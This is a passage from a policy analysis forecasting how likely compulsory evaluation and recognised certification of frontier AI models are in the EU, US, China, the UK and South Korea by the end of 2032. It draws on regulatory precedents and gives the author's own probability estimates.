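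A serious incident could speed up certification, but the precedents suggest that it would speed up the use of existing powers much more. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash because they already had the power to do so. Europe's new medical device regulation did not apply until almost ten years after the PIP breast implant scandal became international news at the end of 2011. After an AI disaster, governments would probably use their existing powers within weeks, but a certification scheme would follow years later unless someone had already prepared the standards.

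Automated testing may also make certification faster for AI models than for medical devices. A device maker may have to wait months for clinical results, while an evaluator can run a thousand tests on a model overnight, even if interpreting the results takes longer.

Other differences make certification slower for AI. The EU's cybersecurity scheme, the device regulation and CMMC all built on requirements that engineers had used for years, and they were still late. For frontier models, people must first write the standard and agree on a pass mark, and late standards have already helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. Having many willing assessors would not shorten that stage much.

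Frequent model releases don't fit the usual certification timetable either. Assessing a medical device typically takes at least nine months. If an AI assessment took that long, a company that released a major model every four months would launch two more before the first assessment was finished.

Rivalry between states could also delay mandatory certification. The Pentagon wanted to put "speed to capability" first when it suspended CMMC, and a government that feared losing an AI race could give the same reason for delaying certification. A country might also hold back its own scheme until its rivals had one. Rivalry would affect compulsory evaluation less, because a developer can keep selling its model while the government tests it.

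These differences make compulsory evaluation likely to spread faster than earlier certificates did. They help certification less, because the main obstacle is now the lack of a standard rather than the number of assessors.

### Three outcomes for the end of 2032

"Enforced certification" can mean several things, and the dates differ a great deal between them. Each of these outcomes has the end of 2032 as its deadline:

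- **Compulsory evaluation in one major jurisdiction.** A government has used a legal power to have its own staff or an independent body test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or has penalised a company for refusing. China's present filing does not count, because it tests mainly what a chatbot says. Nor does CAISI's test of Fable in June 2026, which no rule required.
- **Compulsory evaluation in several.** At least three jurisdictions have done this, with the EU counted as one.
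- **A required certificate that several recognise.** At least one major jurisdiction forbids the sale of a frontier model without a certificate and enforces the ban, and at least three accept the same certificate or the test results behind it.

| Outcome | Conditions already met | What must still happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation in one** | The EU has the legal duty, the power to demand access, a procedure and fines | The Commission orders an evaluation and completes it, or fines a refusal | First order by about 2031, to allow time for delays |
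| **Evaluation in several** | EU powers; risk duties in South Korea; a working system of compulsory filing in China; experienced testers in the UK and US | At least two more governments require outside tests for dangerous capabilities and enforce the duty | Laws by about 2030 |
| **A recognised certificate** | Shared test exercises and some guidance on methods | A standard with a pass mark, accredited assessors, a law that requires the certificate, and agreements to accept it | Law by 2027 at the usual pace or 2029 at a fast one; standard by about 2029; agreements signed by about 2030 |

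The dates for evaluation in several jurisdictions allow two years from law to enforcement, as the AI Act did. The date for signing agreements leaves slightly less time for them to take effect than the nearly three years the aviation agreement took. Governments can have a recognised certificate by 2032 only if all of the steps overlap. If they waited for the standard before drafting the law, or for the law before training assessors, they would miss that date by years.

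### Forecasts, public opinion and the industry

Published AI forecasts mostly concern what models will be able to do rather than what the law will require. The best known, *AI 2027*, is a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. They have since moved some of their dates, but if the forecast is even roughly right, certification that becomes compulsory in 2032 would come after the period they worry about most.

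Official timetables for mandatory certification have been unreliable. In 2020 the Pentagon planned to require CMMC in all relevant contracts by October 2025. The EU's deadline for older medical devices moved from May 2024 to December 2027 for some devices and December 2028 for others, a delay of roughly three and a half to four and a half years. The AI Act's high-risk rules have slipped by at least 16 months so far. All three dates moved later, so if a government promised AI certification by 2031, the mid-2030s would be a more likely date. The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, however, began on the date set in the law.

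Voters are unlikely to be the obstacle to mandatory certification. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In Britain, a 2025 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88 percent thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a harmful AI product. Neither question was about certification, and people who support safety rules may feel differently when a product they use every day is delayed or becomes unavailable. Polls would probably have shown support for medical device regulation too, but the EU still postponed its certification deadline when devices were about to run out.

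Developers have moved towards outside checks but remain divided over government approval of releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that having to get government approval before a release would be disastrous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block a release. That goes well beyond September's White House accord, which provides for auditors hired by the companies.

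Many safety advocates want more than that. In 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors proposed safety standards for frontier models, with licences as one way to enforce them. Others, including SaferAI and Brundage and colleagues, would start with existing powers and methods. The precedents favour this approach, because a scheme requiring the highest assurance at once would need assessors and methods that don't exist.

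Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a given capability keeps falling, so more people could build such models without a licence, while licensed companies would face less competition. Long delays before enforcement strengthen the point about falling costs, because a capability that only five companies had when a legislature drafted the law might be in models that anyone could download by the time enforcement began. The objection is weaker against a scheme that covers only the current frontier, because few organisations can afford to train the newest models. Such a scheme would delay but not prevent the spread of a dangerous capability, and its value would depend on how well governments used the time.

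### How likely each outcome is

These likelihoods are the author's judgement, not a published forecast:

| Outcome by the end of 2032 | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Compulsory evaluation enforced in at least one major jurisdiction | 90% |
| Compulsory evaluation enforced in at least three | 45% |
| A required certificate that at least three recognise | 5% |

The EU is most likely to be first, with a chance of about 80 percent. The Commission has six years to use a power it already holds over about ten companies, while models are becoming much more capable. The Commission might still never issue an order, because a company that expects one can offer access without it. American trade pressure could also make the Commission hesitate, or lawmakers could weaken the Act.

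The estimates for the others are 45 percent for the US, 45 percent for China, 40 percent for the UK and 20 percent for South Korea. The US will elect a new president in 2028, and bills with compulsory audits already have sponsors in both parties. China has the administrative capacity and has promised new safety standards, but it may keep testing for other things. The UK has the testers and a parliamentary committee in favour, but the government has no timetable for a bill. Under South Korea's law, developers assess their own risks, and the fines are tiny.

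In the table, the probability that at least one jurisdiction succeeds is 90 percent, and the probability that at least three do is 45 percent. If the jurisdictions' chances were independent, these figures would be 97 and about 42 percent. But a disaster would push several governments to act at once, and a long period without one would let several relax, so it is a little more likely both that none of them acts and that many do.

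The chance that at least one major jurisdiction enforces a certification requirement for frontier models by the end of 2032 is about 25 percent. The jurisdiction would have to pass a law by 2029 and start enforcing it unusually quickly. If that happened, the chance that at least three jurisdictions would accept the certificate or its test results by the same date is perhaps 20 percent, because the other governments would need time to see whether certification worked. The chance of both is therefore about 5 percent.

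If the Commission ordered a company to give it access to a frontier model, the first likelihood would rise to nearly 100 percent once the evaluation was complete. If the Commission had issued no such order by the end of 2029 and had settled every dispute informally, 70 percent would be more reasonable. The second likelihood depends most on what the United States and China do. A US federal law requiring outside evaluation by the end of 2028 would raise it to about 65 percent, as would a Chinese standard requiring outside tests of models' cyberattack or weapons capabilities. A court ruling against the Commission's access powers would lower both likelihoods.

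The chance of a recognised certificate would rise most, to about 15 percent, if the American, British and European testing bodies published a shared pass mark for at least one danger, such as help with biological weapons, by 2028. A narrow certificate for that danger could then be ready in time. The chance would rise less if the Commission proposed in 2027 to require certificates, because the EU could pass the law and then wait years for the standard. If neither has happened by the end of 2028, the chance is closer to 1 percent.
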